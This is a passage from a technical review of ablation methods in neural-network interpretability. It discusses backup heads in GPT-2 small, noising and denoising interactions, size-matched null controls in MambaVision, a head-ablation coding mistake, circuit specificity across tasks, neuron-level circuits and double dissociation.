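Single effects also don't combine along a chain. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, ablating an early component may leave the output unchanged even though that component strongly affects a later one that strongly affects the output. Mueller found a practical consequence in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had found a feature that helps the model continue numbered lists, but their circuit included nothing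 that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature instead of on the final prediction, and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

### Shapley values for thousands of neurons

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied Shapley values to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, the convolutional counterpart of neurons. For filter i in a network of n filters, the value is

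φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where S runs over all sets of other filters, V(S) is the accuracy when only the filters in S are working, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. They mean-ablated the rest without retraining. They chose this formula because it is the only way to divide the total performance that meets three conditions: a filter that never changes the performance gets 0, filters that are interchangeable in every set get equal values, and values for two performance measures add up when the measures do.

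An exact calculation would have to consider every set of filters, and the number of sets has more than 5,000 digits. Ghorbani and Zou instead removed filters in random orders and averaged the resulting drops. They saved time by concentrating on filters that might belong to the top 100, and by stopping each sequence once the network had almost stopped working. The computation still needed about 45 million forward passes by their count, and took 21 hours on 100 12-core machines.

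Shapley values helped find important groups of filters. Removing the 20 highest-ranked filters cut accuracy from 74 to 8 percent, while removing 20 random ones made no difference. Shapley values also worked better than ablating filters one at a time for finding those that matter for a particular class of images.

However, the Shapley values depend heavily on how quickly the network collapses. Most sequences ended before 1,500 filters had been removed, and every later removal counted as zero. Suppose the network works until exactly 1,500 filters (8.7 percent) are missing, and consider two filters whose joint removal would cause a damage of 1. If the network needs both, each gets a value of about 0.083, because removing it before the collapse usually causes the full damage. If either is enough, each gets only about 0.004, because both must be removed before the collapse to cause any damage.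 The two cases have equal Shapley values in the two-part model, but here they differ by a factor of 22. In a large network that fails early, Shapley values can therefore undervalue redundant components almost as badly as single ablations do.

### Finding backups by removing the primary heads first

An experimenter who already suspects which components have substitutes doesn't need to average over all possible sets. Gong and colleagues remove one chosen set and test what becomes important afterward. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the eight backup heads alone lowers it by 0.30. Removing all eleven lowers it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the eleven single effects (0.67). The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72 logits, more than either group's own effect. For random sets of the same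 size, the single effects roughly add up to the joint effect.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary set S:

score(u) = E(u, with S removed) − E(u, with S present)

E(u) measures how much the model's output changes when head u is ablated. Gong and colleagues calculate it as the variance of the logit changes across tokens, weighting each token by its original probability. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change E, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged. For small changes, E is about twice the KL divergence. A head that is equally important in both conditions scores 0, and a backup gets a positive score. Scoring 141 heads takes 283 evaluations. The score includes interactions of every order between a head and the primary set, but doesn't measure them separately.

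Their proof that this extra condition can be necessary uses a small model with a backup b and an irrelevant component n. Its logits are

base + [q + (1 − q)b] × w

where w is the contribution that favors the correct answer, and q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it isn't. Both b and n have an activation of 1, which ablation sets to 0. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b, so ablating b has no effect and the slope with respect to b is zero. The same is true of n, which doesn't occur in the formula. Any score based on a component's activation, slope and single ablation effect in the intact model must therefore give b and n the same value. Once q is 0, the bracket equals b, and ablating b removes w while ablating n still does nothing.

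The proof covers only those three measurements. It doesn't rule out finding backups in an intact model by other means, such as examining their weights, attention patterns or how their activity relates to that of other heads. Gong and colleagues found that ranking heads by how strongly their activity correlates with that of the name movers works almost as well as their own method.

Rankings were compared by the probability that a documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, against 0.603 for single ablation and 0.665 for the best of the other scores based on the intact model's activations, slopes and ablation effects. The correlation with the name movers' activity reached 0.93. Measuring heads only after removing the primary set, without subtracting their original effect, gave 0.758. Despite conditional co-ablation's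 high score, only four of its eight highest-ranked heads were documented backups.

Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three important heads would expose the same backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, change in the output and depth in the network. On new prompts, removing these matched sets gave an average score of 0.40, slightly below chance, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage their removal does. Removing the name movers together with four unrelated heads lowered the score to 0.74, so a poorly chosen primary set can make the method work less well.

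The experimenter also has to know the set already, and IOI in GPT-2 small is the only case with documented backups to check against. For a broader test, Gong and colleagues removed other groups of heads and measured how much each remaining head compensated. The scores agreed with these measurements in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. So the method has worked well on one known circuit, but the evidence that it finds compensating heads elsewhere is much weaker.

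### What noising and denoising measure

Even the ablation of a single component involves an interaction, because the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analyze this for experiments with a clean prompt and an altered one. There are two ways to test a component M:

- Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and gives M the output it has on the altered prompt. This is counterfactual ablation.
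- Denoising runs the model on the altered prompt and gives M its clean output.

Let Y be a measure of performance, such as the logit difference. Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), the performance lost when only M is altered. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), the performance gained when only M is clean:

NIE = Y(all clean) − Y(only M altered)

PIE = Y(only M clean) − Y(all altered)

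The difference between them is the interaction term, INT:

INT = Y(all clean) − Y(only M altered) − Y(only M clean) + Y(all altered)

Subtracting the formula for PIE from the one for NIE gives these four terms, so NIE = PIE + INT. Noising therefore measures the effect of M by itself plus an amount that depends on the rest of the model.

In the two-part example, let M be one part and everything that bypasses M the other, and let performance Y be 1 when the model works. If either part is enough, altering M does no harm and restoring it repairs everything, so NIE is 0, PIE is 1 and INT is −1. If the model needs both parts, NIE is 1, PIE is 0 and INT is 1. The signs are the reverse of those in the table because Y measures performance, not loss.

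In a transformer, a bypass always exists. The residual stream carries earlier information past every component, and an attention head also has other heads working beside it. Later layers receive the sum of M's output and the bypass. If they responded linearly to that sum, the two effects would simply add up, but attention, MLP blocks and normalization are all nonlinear. Suppose the output is z², and that M and the bypass each add 1 to z when clean and 0 when altered. Then NIE is 4 − 1 = 3, PIE is 1 − 0 = 1, and INT is 2. In general,

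INT = (change in M) × (average curvature) × (change in the bypass)

For vectors, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives. In the example it is 2 everywhere, so INT is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. INT is zero if M has the same output on both prompts, if the bypass is the same on both, or if the effects of M and the bypass on the output add up over the range of values tested. A trained transformer will therefore almost always have some interaction, but it can be very small.

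The gap between a head's noising and denoising effects depends largely on how different the two prompts are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared rankings of GPT-2 small's heads by NIE and by PIE on several tasks. For subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. For IOI, it was 0.919 when they swapped the two names but 0.509 when they replaced the names with three unrelated ones. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was only 0.15, so knowing a head's rank under noising would hardly help to predict its rank under denoising.

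The NIE and PIE rankings each miss some heads. Name mover 9.9 has the highest PIE in GPT-2 small, 2.58 logits, but its INT of −2.28 reduces its NIE to 0.29, which ranks twelfth. Name mover 9.6 has a PIE of 1.09 but looks harmful under noising, with an NIE of −0.47. Denoising misses the heads that detect the repeated name. Head 5.5 ranks second by NIE, at 1.08 logits, but its PIE is only 0.02. Restoring it on a prompt with three different names has little effect because later heads have no repeated name to process.

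Choosing similar prompts to avoid the interaction isn't a general solution. With swapped names, the two rankings nearly agree, but head 5.5 and three others of its type drop out of the top 26 by NIE, because those prompts hardly test what these heads compute.

### When ablating everything does less damage

For a group of components, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect of noising equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction for every pair, every set of three, and so on up to the whole group. (These interactions between components have the same sign as in the table, so a positive one means that the joint damage exceeds the sum.)

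They found both positive and negative interactions among the early MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on a task that requires completing a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. This suggests that their functions overlap. Each block also had a visible effect on its own, which fits Mueller's observation that redundant components in language models usually do. For MLP 0 and MLP 1, the joint effect was 0.286 less than the sum. If MLP 1 uses what MLP 0 produces, ablating MLP 0 already removes part of MLP 1's contribution, and adding the two single effects counts that part twice.

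The discrepancy can be large when larger groups are ablated. On 1,000 IOI prompts, replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads alone lowered it by 1.44, so the interaction between the two groups is about −2.5. These 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model toward the wrong name, and ablating them too raises the logit difference by 1.08.

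Wang and colleagues measured a logit difference of 3.56 in the intact model. If it was similar here, ablating all heads left the two names with nearly equal logits, while ablating only the circuit gave the wrong name the higher logit. A damaged model can do worse with conflicting information than with none, as happens with spoofing in a single ablation, so the circuit isn't more important than the whole set of heads that contains it.

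Group ablations can also cast doubt on the labels that earlier group ablations produced. If a backup takes over for the name movers, ablating it should do more damage once they have been ablated. The effect barely changed for heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four that Wang and colleagues described as most like name movers. The effect of ablating head 10.2, which had seemed less similar, rose from 0.05 to 0.31 logits, and head 11.2 switched from harming the answer by 0.36 logits to helping it by 0.24. In their dose experiment, Ahmad and colleagues also found no reliable response for head 10.1. But the results may depend on the replacement value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used outputs from altered prompts, Wang and colleagues used means, and Gong and colleagues used zeros in their main experiments.

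### What patching one site at a time can't distinguish

Researchers often explain a whole circuit by combining effects measured one component at a time. This assumes that a head that contributes 0.5 logits would still contribute 0.5 if another head changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why experiments on one head at a time generally can't test that assumption.

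Suppose head A normally outputs 0 and head B copies A's output. Consider two explanations of the final output, where a and b are the outputs of the heads:

- a + b
- a + b + 5a(b − a)

If the experimenter sets only A to 1, B also becomes 1, and both explanations predict 2. If the experimenter sets only B to 1, both predict 1. The extra term is zero in both experiments, because b equals a in the first and a is 0 in the second. More measurements on A alone or B alone would therefore not distinguish the explanations. The experimenter has to set A to 1 while holding B at 0, in which case the first explanation predicts 1 and the second predicts −4.

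Kadu and colleagues calculate that when components are connected in this linear way, and the possible explanations are polynomials of up to third degree, experiments on one component at a time can't detect 30 percent of the dimensions of that class with two components and 71 percent with five. Real connections are less regular, and in 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single-component experiments always gave some information about every possible third-degree term. But in 171 of those runs, changing both components together made the kind of interaction that a linear connection would hide more than ten times as visible, in mean square.

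To test directly whether an effect carries over, they measure the output with A changed or unchanged and B changed or unchanged, always forcing B to the chosen value:

contrast = Y(both changed) − Y(A changed) − Y(B changed) + Y(neither changed)

Kadu and colleagues applied the interaction formula to pairs of heads from the IOI circuit, where A was one of the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and B was a name mover. In a typical case, changing A altered B's effect by only 2.6 percent of its usual size, although the largest deviation within a case was typically 17 percent. A preregistered replication with 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small contrast. The planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too close to the numerical noise, so Kadu and colleagues treat the whole result as exploratory.

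This near-additivity is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, because Kadu and colleagues forced the name mover's output and so excluded the main way the earlier head influences it. Their result concerns how the rest of the model combines two given outputs. In an ordinary ablation of the earlier head, the name mover would attend to different tokens and produce a different output.

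Kadu and colleagues also couldn't predict the contrasts from single experiments. They fitted a third-degree polynomial to data from one head at a time, and its predictions had a typical error of 7.45 logits. Guessing that every contrast was zero gave an error of 0.01. Running the missing combinations takes two extra measurements per tested state, which is little work for one pair of heads.

### What single, pairwise and group ablations allow one to claim

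A single ablation measures how much the loss rises, on a particular text and with a particular replacement value, when one component is removed and the rest of the model is left intact. This is enough to decide whether to remove that component alone. But the increase can't be treated as the component's share of the model's performance, because such shares may add up to much more or less than the whole.

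Ablating a pair shows whether the effect of one component depends on the presence of the other, but not why. A positive interaction may come from overlapping functions, from a later unit whose output levels off, or from the shape of the loss. A lack of pairwise interactions also doesn't rule out redundancy. If any one of three parts is enough, ablating one or two of them has no effect, so all single effects and pairwise interactions are zero. Only ablating all three shows that the model relies on them. An experimenter can test all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, but there are 487,344 sets of three.

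If ablating a group of components raises the loss, the model relies on something in that group. Not every member necessarily matters, since adding idle components to the group wouldn't change the loss. To find out which members matter, the experimenter can restore them one at a time while the others remain ablated. If ablating a group does little damage, the model can perform well without the whole group, but it might perform badly when only some of the members are ablated. In the IOI experiment, the damage was worse when 118 heads were left in place than when they were ablated too.

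## Does the damage reflect what the component computes, or would any disturbance do the same?

Ablating a component removes its information, but it also moves the residual stream away from the values that later layers normally receive. Suppose that ablating a head raises the loss on some task by 0.1 nats. Experimenters can compare this with the effect of an arbitrary change of the same size at the same place. If that change also raises the loss by 0.1 nats, the increase may reflect how sensitive the network is at that place and not anything the head computes. Experimenters can also measure the damage from the ablation on tasks that should not depend on the head. If the damage is just as large on those tasks, the head may do something that every task needs.

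### Building a disturbance of equal size

Optimal ablation tries to minimize spoofing, Li and Janson's term for the harm caused by the replacement value. A size-matched null instead measures the harm from a disturbance unrelated to the component's output. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) built such nulls for MambaVision, a family of image classifiers. These models divide an image into patches and process them with attention blocks and with Mamba mixers, which carry information from patch to patch in a running summary.

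If a block outputs x and its average output is x̄, mean ablation adds

Δ = x̄ − x

to the residual stream. Δ is a list of numbers, one for each channel (dimension) of the stream. For the shuffled null, Kousar and Zia added the same numbers in a different order. The shuffled change is exactly as large as Δ and enters at the same place, but it no longer lines up with what the block computed. They used one order per block for all images and averaged the results over ten orders. For a second null, they kept each number in its own channel and flipped the sign of about half of them. The content effect compares the two kinds of damage:

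C = accuracy under the null − accuracy under the ablation

A positive C means that the real ablation does more harm than an unrelated change of the same size.

For example, suppose Δ is (2, 0, 0, 0) and later layers read only the first channel, so the damage is the square of the change in that channel. The ablation causes a damage of 4. A random shuffle leaves the 2 in the first channel one time in four, so the shuffled null causes an average damage of 1. If the later layers were equally sensitive to all four channels, the ablation and the null would cause the same damage. The comparison therefore tests whether the direction of the change matters once its size is fixed. Sign flips would cause a damage of 4 whether the later layers read only the first channel or all four equally, so they can miss a dependence that shuffling reveals.

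### What the nulls reproduce

MambaVision-T, the smallest of the three models in the study, classifies 82.2 percent of 50,000 test images correctly. It has 12 mixer blocks, six with attention and six of the Mamba type. Ablating one block lowers accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points. The shuffled nulls, which are unrelated changes of the same size at the same place, do similar damage, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across blocks. The fifth block has the largest ablation loss, but its shuffled nulls lower accuracy slightly more than the ablation does, so its high rank is not evidence that its content matters most.

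A null is useful only if its results can differ from the ablation's, so Kousar and Zia also tested two transformers without Mamba mixers, DeiT-Small and Swin-T. The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points for some of the blocks.

| Block | Ablation | Shuffled null | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, fifth | 1.13 | 1.29 | −0.16 |
| MambaVision-T, twelfth | 0.23 | 0.04 | +0.19 |
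| Swin-T, fourth | 1.92 | 0.92 | +1.01 |
| Swin-T, twelfth | 0.81 | 2.06 | −1.25 |
| DeiT-Small, second | 9.66 | 5.44 | +4.22 |
| DeiT-Small, first | 1.36 | 10.11 | −8.75 |

The largest positive content effect is 0.19 points in MambaVision-T, 1.0 in Swin-T and 4.2 in DeiT-Small. The negative effects in the table are harder to interpret, because shuffling can move a large value into a channel that normally carries only small ones, and this may do more harm than replacing the block's output with its average. A negative effect therefore shows that direction matters, but not that the block's content is useless. In MambaVision-T, the sign-flip null avoids this problem and leads to nearly the same conclusions.

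Averaged over all 12 blocks of MambaVision-T, the content effect is −0.016 points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.044 to +0.016, well within the margin of ±0.10 points that Kousar and Zia chose before the main runs. The average is weak evidence by itself, because positive and negative effects cancel. In Swin-T, it is only +0.07 points even though eight of the 12 blocks have clear content effects. The stronger evidence is that only one block of MambaVision-T has a clear content effect.

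A single random shuffle can also be misleading. For the first block of Swin-T, one shuffle gave an estimated content effect of 1.65 points, while the average over ten was 0.32.

### Small effects and small damage

A block whose ablation costs 0.1 points can hardly have a positive content effect of 1 point. Ablating one block costs an average of 0.34 points in MambaVision-T, but 1.66 in Swin-T and 2.10 in DeiT-Small, so the contrast between the models comes partly from how little damage there is to explain. Kousar and Zia therefore calculated the content effect relative to the damage:

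R = √[ Σ max(C² − v, 0) / Σ d² ]

The sums run over a model's blocks, d is the damage from ablating a block, and v is the part of C² expected from sampling noise. R is 0 if the nulls reproduce the damage of every block, and 1 if the content effects are typically as large as the damage.

Measured by accuracy, R is 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.42 for the middle-sized MambaVision model, 0.25 for the largest, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. Relative to the damage it suffers, MambaVision therefore depends on content about as much as Swin-T does. DeiT-Small's high value comes largely from its first layer, where the null did far more harm than the ablation. Recalculating R from the published figures without that layer gives about 0.46, close to the middle-sized MambaVision model's value.

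The nulls also show where a network is fragile. In MambaVision-T, changes of about 19 percent of the size of the residual stream caused a loss of 0.58 points at the sixth block and 0.08 points at the second. The attention blocks are generally more sensitive, which would make attention look more important in an ordinary ablation study. But each stage puts its Mamba blocks before its attention blocks, so the experiment can't show whether the sensitivity comes from attention or from depth.

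An ablation and its null can also do equal damage for different reasons. The ablation might make the model misclassify some images because it removes information the model needs, while the null disturbs the model and makes it misclassify an equal number of other images. A block's content can matter more on some sets of images than on others. On clean images, ablating the first block of MambaVision-T did only 0.08 points more damage than its null. When Kousar and Zia added noise to the images, the difference rose to 4.07 points.

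### The same comparison in nats

In MambaVision-T, ablation and the null had nearly the same effect on accuracy, but not on the probability of the correct class. Their effects on its log-probability differed measurably for almost every block, by up to about 0.1 nats. Ablation lowered it more than the null did for the first four blocks, and the null lowered it more for the last two. Ablating the last block raised the probability of the correct class on average while lowering accuracy.

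To explain these differences, Kousar and Zia measure the rank of the correct class among all 1,000 classes, which doesn't change when every logit grows or shrinks by the same factor. The ablations and nulls worsened this rank by almost the same amount. In the fifth block, for example, the average of ln(1 + rank) rose by 0.0238 under ablation and by 0.0235 under the shuffled null. Most of the difference in nats therefore comes from the model's confidence, not its ordering of the classes. MambaVision-T is unusually underconfident, with an average confidence of 61 percent, so a change that raises its confidence can reduce the loss without improving recognition.

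A researcher who compares an ablation with a null only in nats could mistake such a shift in confidence for lost evidence. The rank of the correct token would provide the same check for a language model.

### When several blocks go at once

Content matters far more in MambaVision when several blocks are missing. Ablating all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T causes a loss of 20.6 points, 7.0 times the sum of the six separate effects. Ablating all six Mamba blocks causes a loss of 3.9 points, 3.7 times the sum. Across the three model sizes, the ratio ranges from 3.7 to 8.4 for both groups.

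Some of this excess could come from changes that add up. Two changes of length 1 make a change of length 2 if they point in the same direction, but only 1.41 if they are at right angles. Shuffling each block in its own random order destroys any such alignment and makes the null too mild. Kousar and Zia therefore also used one order for all blocks in a stage, which preserves the alignment. For the attention group, this null caused a loss of 7.8 points, compared with 4.2 when each block had its own order, still much less than the real loss of 20.6. In all three models, the aligned nulls did 1.4 to 2.5 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

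The blocks in a group therefore carry information that the model can replace when one block is missing but not when all of them are. The evidence is weaker for pairs. Aligned nulls reproduced nearly all of the extra damage in three of the four most strongly interacting pairs of attention blocks. The real interaction was clearly larger only for the fifth and sixth blocks, by 0.84 points. Kousar and Zia's results apply directly to one family of image classifiers, but in a language model, too, a component could still matter as part of a group even if ablating it alone does no more harm than its null.

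### Ablating the wrong thing

No control can help if the code doesn't ablate the intended component. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found such a mistake in an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small.

The 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small each produce 64 numbers. The model joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives the 768 numbers that the attention block adds to the residual stream. The first 64 numbers come only from the first head before the multiplication, but afterward each number can contain contributions from all 12 heads. The program set 64 numbers to zero after the multiplication, so it removed part of every head's contribution without removing any head completely.

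Suppose two heads output a and b, and the matrix turns these into (a + b, a − b). If a is 3 and b is 1, the block outputs (4, 2). Correctly ablating the first head sets a to 0, which gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first number of the output instead gives (0, 2), where the 2 still includes the first head's contribution.

Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads. The two sets of effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and their five most important heads were all different. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model of the same type, the correlation was 0.001. The mistake is easy to make because researchers usually intervene through a hook, and the end of the attention block is a natural place to put one. A hook is a piece of code that changes values as they pass a chosen point in the model. Huang's corrected program includes a test to check that, before the multiplication, the hook zeroes the chosen head's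 64 numbers and leaves the other 704 unchanged.

### Floors and ceilings

In Huang's main task, the model received four common words, a period, and the first three words again, and had to complete the repetition by giving the fourth. A second task, adding two numbers from 1 to 20, tested whether heads that matter for copying also matter on other tasks.

GPT-2 small completed 99.5 percent of the copying prompts correctly and none of the addition prompts. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so it can't show any damage to addition. An ablation that disrupted the model in every respect would lower copying accuracy and leave addition accuracy at zero, making the ablated heads look perfectly specific to copying. Copying accuracy, which starts near its ceiling, can show large damage but not a loss of confidence that leaves the correct word ranked first.

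Huang avoided both problems by measuring the log-probability of the correct answer, which averaged −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 for addition. This solves only part of the problem with addition, because the intact model can't add. An ablation that makes the correct sum even less likely doesn't remove any ability. A control task that the intact model performs fairly well would give stronger evidence.

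### Random heads and heads from the same layers

Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying prompts, then measured their effects on another 100 to keep chance from exaggerating the results. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both sets of prompts (rank correlation 0.974).

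For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads. Their average effect was 0.029 nats. Because four of the five chosen heads are in the first two layers, a comparison with heads from anywhere in the model might only show that early layers are sensitive. Huang therefore drew another 1,000 sets that replaced each chosen head with a different head from the same layer. These averaged 0.051 nats. No set of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen heads, so p = (0 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.001, for each comparison.

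These controls show that the chosen heads matter more for copying than other heads in the same layers do. Unlike Kousar and Zia's nulls, they don't match the size of the disturbance. If the chosen heads write unusually large vectors into the residual stream, zeroing them is a larger disturbance than zeroing their neighbors, and part of the 0.412 nats could come from that difference in size. Huang didn't test this, or any replacement value other than zero. Shuffled nulls at the same heads would show how much of the damage remains after accounting for the size of the disturbance.

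The heads were also not clearly specific to copying. Ablating one of them raised the loss on copying by only 0.139 nats more than the loss on addition, which means that the loss on addition also rose by about 0.27 nats. For random sets of heads, the difference was 0.011 nats, but it varied so widely that 7.8 percent of the sets had a difference at least as large as the chosen heads' (p = 0.078). In a larger repetition that Huang had planned in advance, the chosen heads' difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. The corresponding heads in DistilGPT2 passed the test (p = 0.001). So the five heads in GPT-2 small reliably matter for copying, but much of the damage from ablating them may be general disruption.

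### Circuits that every task needs

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests specificity on a larger scale, with five language models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic, IOI and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers ranked all attention heads and MLP blocks by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10 percent. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of the examples. The researchers estimated the effects with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both use gradients to approximate how the answer would change if a component's output were replaced with its output on an altered prompt.

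They then zero-ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. The specificity gap for a task is

gap = drop from ablating its own circuit − average drop from ablating the other five circuits

On average, the gap was 0.7 percentage points for circuits found with EAP-IG and 5.4 for those found with RelP. For instance, ablating the addition circuit would tend to harm addition only slightly more than ablating the circuit for science questions. Mean ablation gave similar gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points.

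For most tasks, ablating these circuits did more damage than ablating the same number of other heads and MLP blocks chosen at random. A researcher who used only this control would have correctly concluded that the circuits were important for their tasks, but would have missed that this was mostly because they contained components important for all the tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of these were MLP blocks.

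A small gap could also be a floor effect. If ablating any of the circuits reduced accuracy on a task to zero, the gap would be zero even if the circuits did different things. The overlap between circuits is separate evidence against specificity, since it doesn't depend on ablation damage. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared an average of 56 percent of the components found in either. The circuits that two methods found for the same task shared only 23 percent.

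The researchers also ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. Even this usually harmed other tasks about as much as the task whose circuit was ablated. Addition was the exception. Ablating its components reduced accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks.

### Finer parts, narrower damage

Circuits built from individual MLP neurons gave a very different result. The specificity gap rose to 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with RelP, so ablating these circuits harmed their own tasks far more than other tasks. IOI was again an exception, as ablating its neuron circuit didn't change its accuracy.

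But the neurons varied greatly from one example to the next. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up about 4 percent of those selected for a single example. For heads and MLP blocks, the figure was 89 percent with EAP-IG and 78 percent with RelP. A neuron circuit is therefore specific to its task but leaves out most of what the model uses on any particular prompt.

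Both findings make sense if neurons have narrow functions. A neuron that handles one topic would matter only for science questions on that topic, while an MLP block with thousands of such neurons would matter for nearly every question. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses neurons partly because of evidence in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

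In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons have narrow functions, against the common view that they mix unrelated concepts. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and notes that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as a single thing.

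The companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined another Qwen model and found that most neurons have either one function or one that accounts for most of their effect. One neuron, for example, mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare second function related to tornadoes. Ablating it on texts about the weather might make it look like a tornado neuron.

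They also tested whether a written description of a neuron captures what the model loses when the neuron is missing. They ablated the neuron and then replaced its output with the activations that a judge model predicted from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73 percent of the damage they considered recoverable. This links the damage to a stated function more directly than ablation alone does. But predicted activations that resemble the real ones also disturb the network less than zeros do, so comparing them with other replacements whose errors are equally large would make the evidence stronger.

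Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published in November. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of the sampled cases or fewer. This is weaker than saying each neuron has one function, because a neuron may contribute different things at different times, or the same thing for unrelated purposes. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Ablating it could harm the model's answers about both computer security and the Bible, although its output has a single meaning.

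Ablating a single component may also have no visible effect, even if its function is narrow. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92 percent of activations in their model's selected experts, and loss rose by only 2.9 percent. The share of neurons that matter varies between models, though. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that, for the same increase in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needs 37.9 percent of its neurons on each token and the largest needs 21.5 percent. The largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons in total.

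### Double dissociation

Researchers who ablate a network can also look for what neurologists call a double dissociation, where removing one part mainly impairs one function and removing another part mainly impairs a different one.

Comparing two ablations on two tasks can show that the components differ in what they affect, not just in how much. Suppose that ablating head A raises the loss by 0.4 nats on copying and by 0.1 on translation. Head A may serve copying, or copying may simply be more sensitive to any ablation. Now suppose that ablating head B raises the loss by 0.1 nats on copying and by 0.3 on translation. If the ablations differed only in overall severity, ablating A would have to be more severe than ablating B to explain the copying results, but less severe to explain the translation results. Severity alone therefore can't explain both.

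This argument compares two ablations on the same task, so it works even if 0.1 nats means something different for copying than for translation. However, both tasks must have room to get worse. Huang's experiment couldn't produce a double dissociation because GPT-2 small can't do addition, and the experiment had no second group of heads that mattered mainly for that task. Two neuron circuits form a double dissociation when ablating each one harms its own task more than ablating the other does. Average gaps of nearly 30 points suggest that many pairs meet this condition.

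Researchers can also create the appearance of specific damage by choosing their cases. In a parable from neuroscience, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers hit with a hammer. She keeps the few whose only problem is the display and finds that they all have damage to the video card. She has located a necessary part but left out every computer with less specific damage. Someone who tests thousands of neurons on dozens of tasks and reports only the clearest double dissociation has the same problem, unless the result also holds on new data.

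### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even a genuine double dissociation doesn't show what a part is for. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers. They simulated its 3,510 transistors running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each game.

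Disabling a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases, stopped all three games in 1,560, and stopped one or two games in the other 385. Because some transistors stopped only one game when disabled, Jonas and Kording jokingly suggest that there might be a Donkey Kong transistor or a Space Invaders transistor. Two transistors form a perfect double dissociation if disabling one stops only Donkey Kong and disabling the other stops only Space Invaders.

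But no transistor in the processor is specifically for running Donkey Kong. Transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Suppose that, of the three games, only Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction while it starts. A transistor needed for that instruction would be necessary for Donkey Kong and not the other two, but it would also be necessary for many programs that Jonas and Kording didn't run. The ablation correctly shows that Donkey Kong needs the transistor, but it is a mistake to name the transistor's function after the task that revealed it.

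Similar caution applies to the 1,565 transistors that seemed to do nothing. Jonas and Kording tested only whether each game started, a yes-or-no measure like accuracy. A transistor that made no difference to that could still matter later in the game or in another program.

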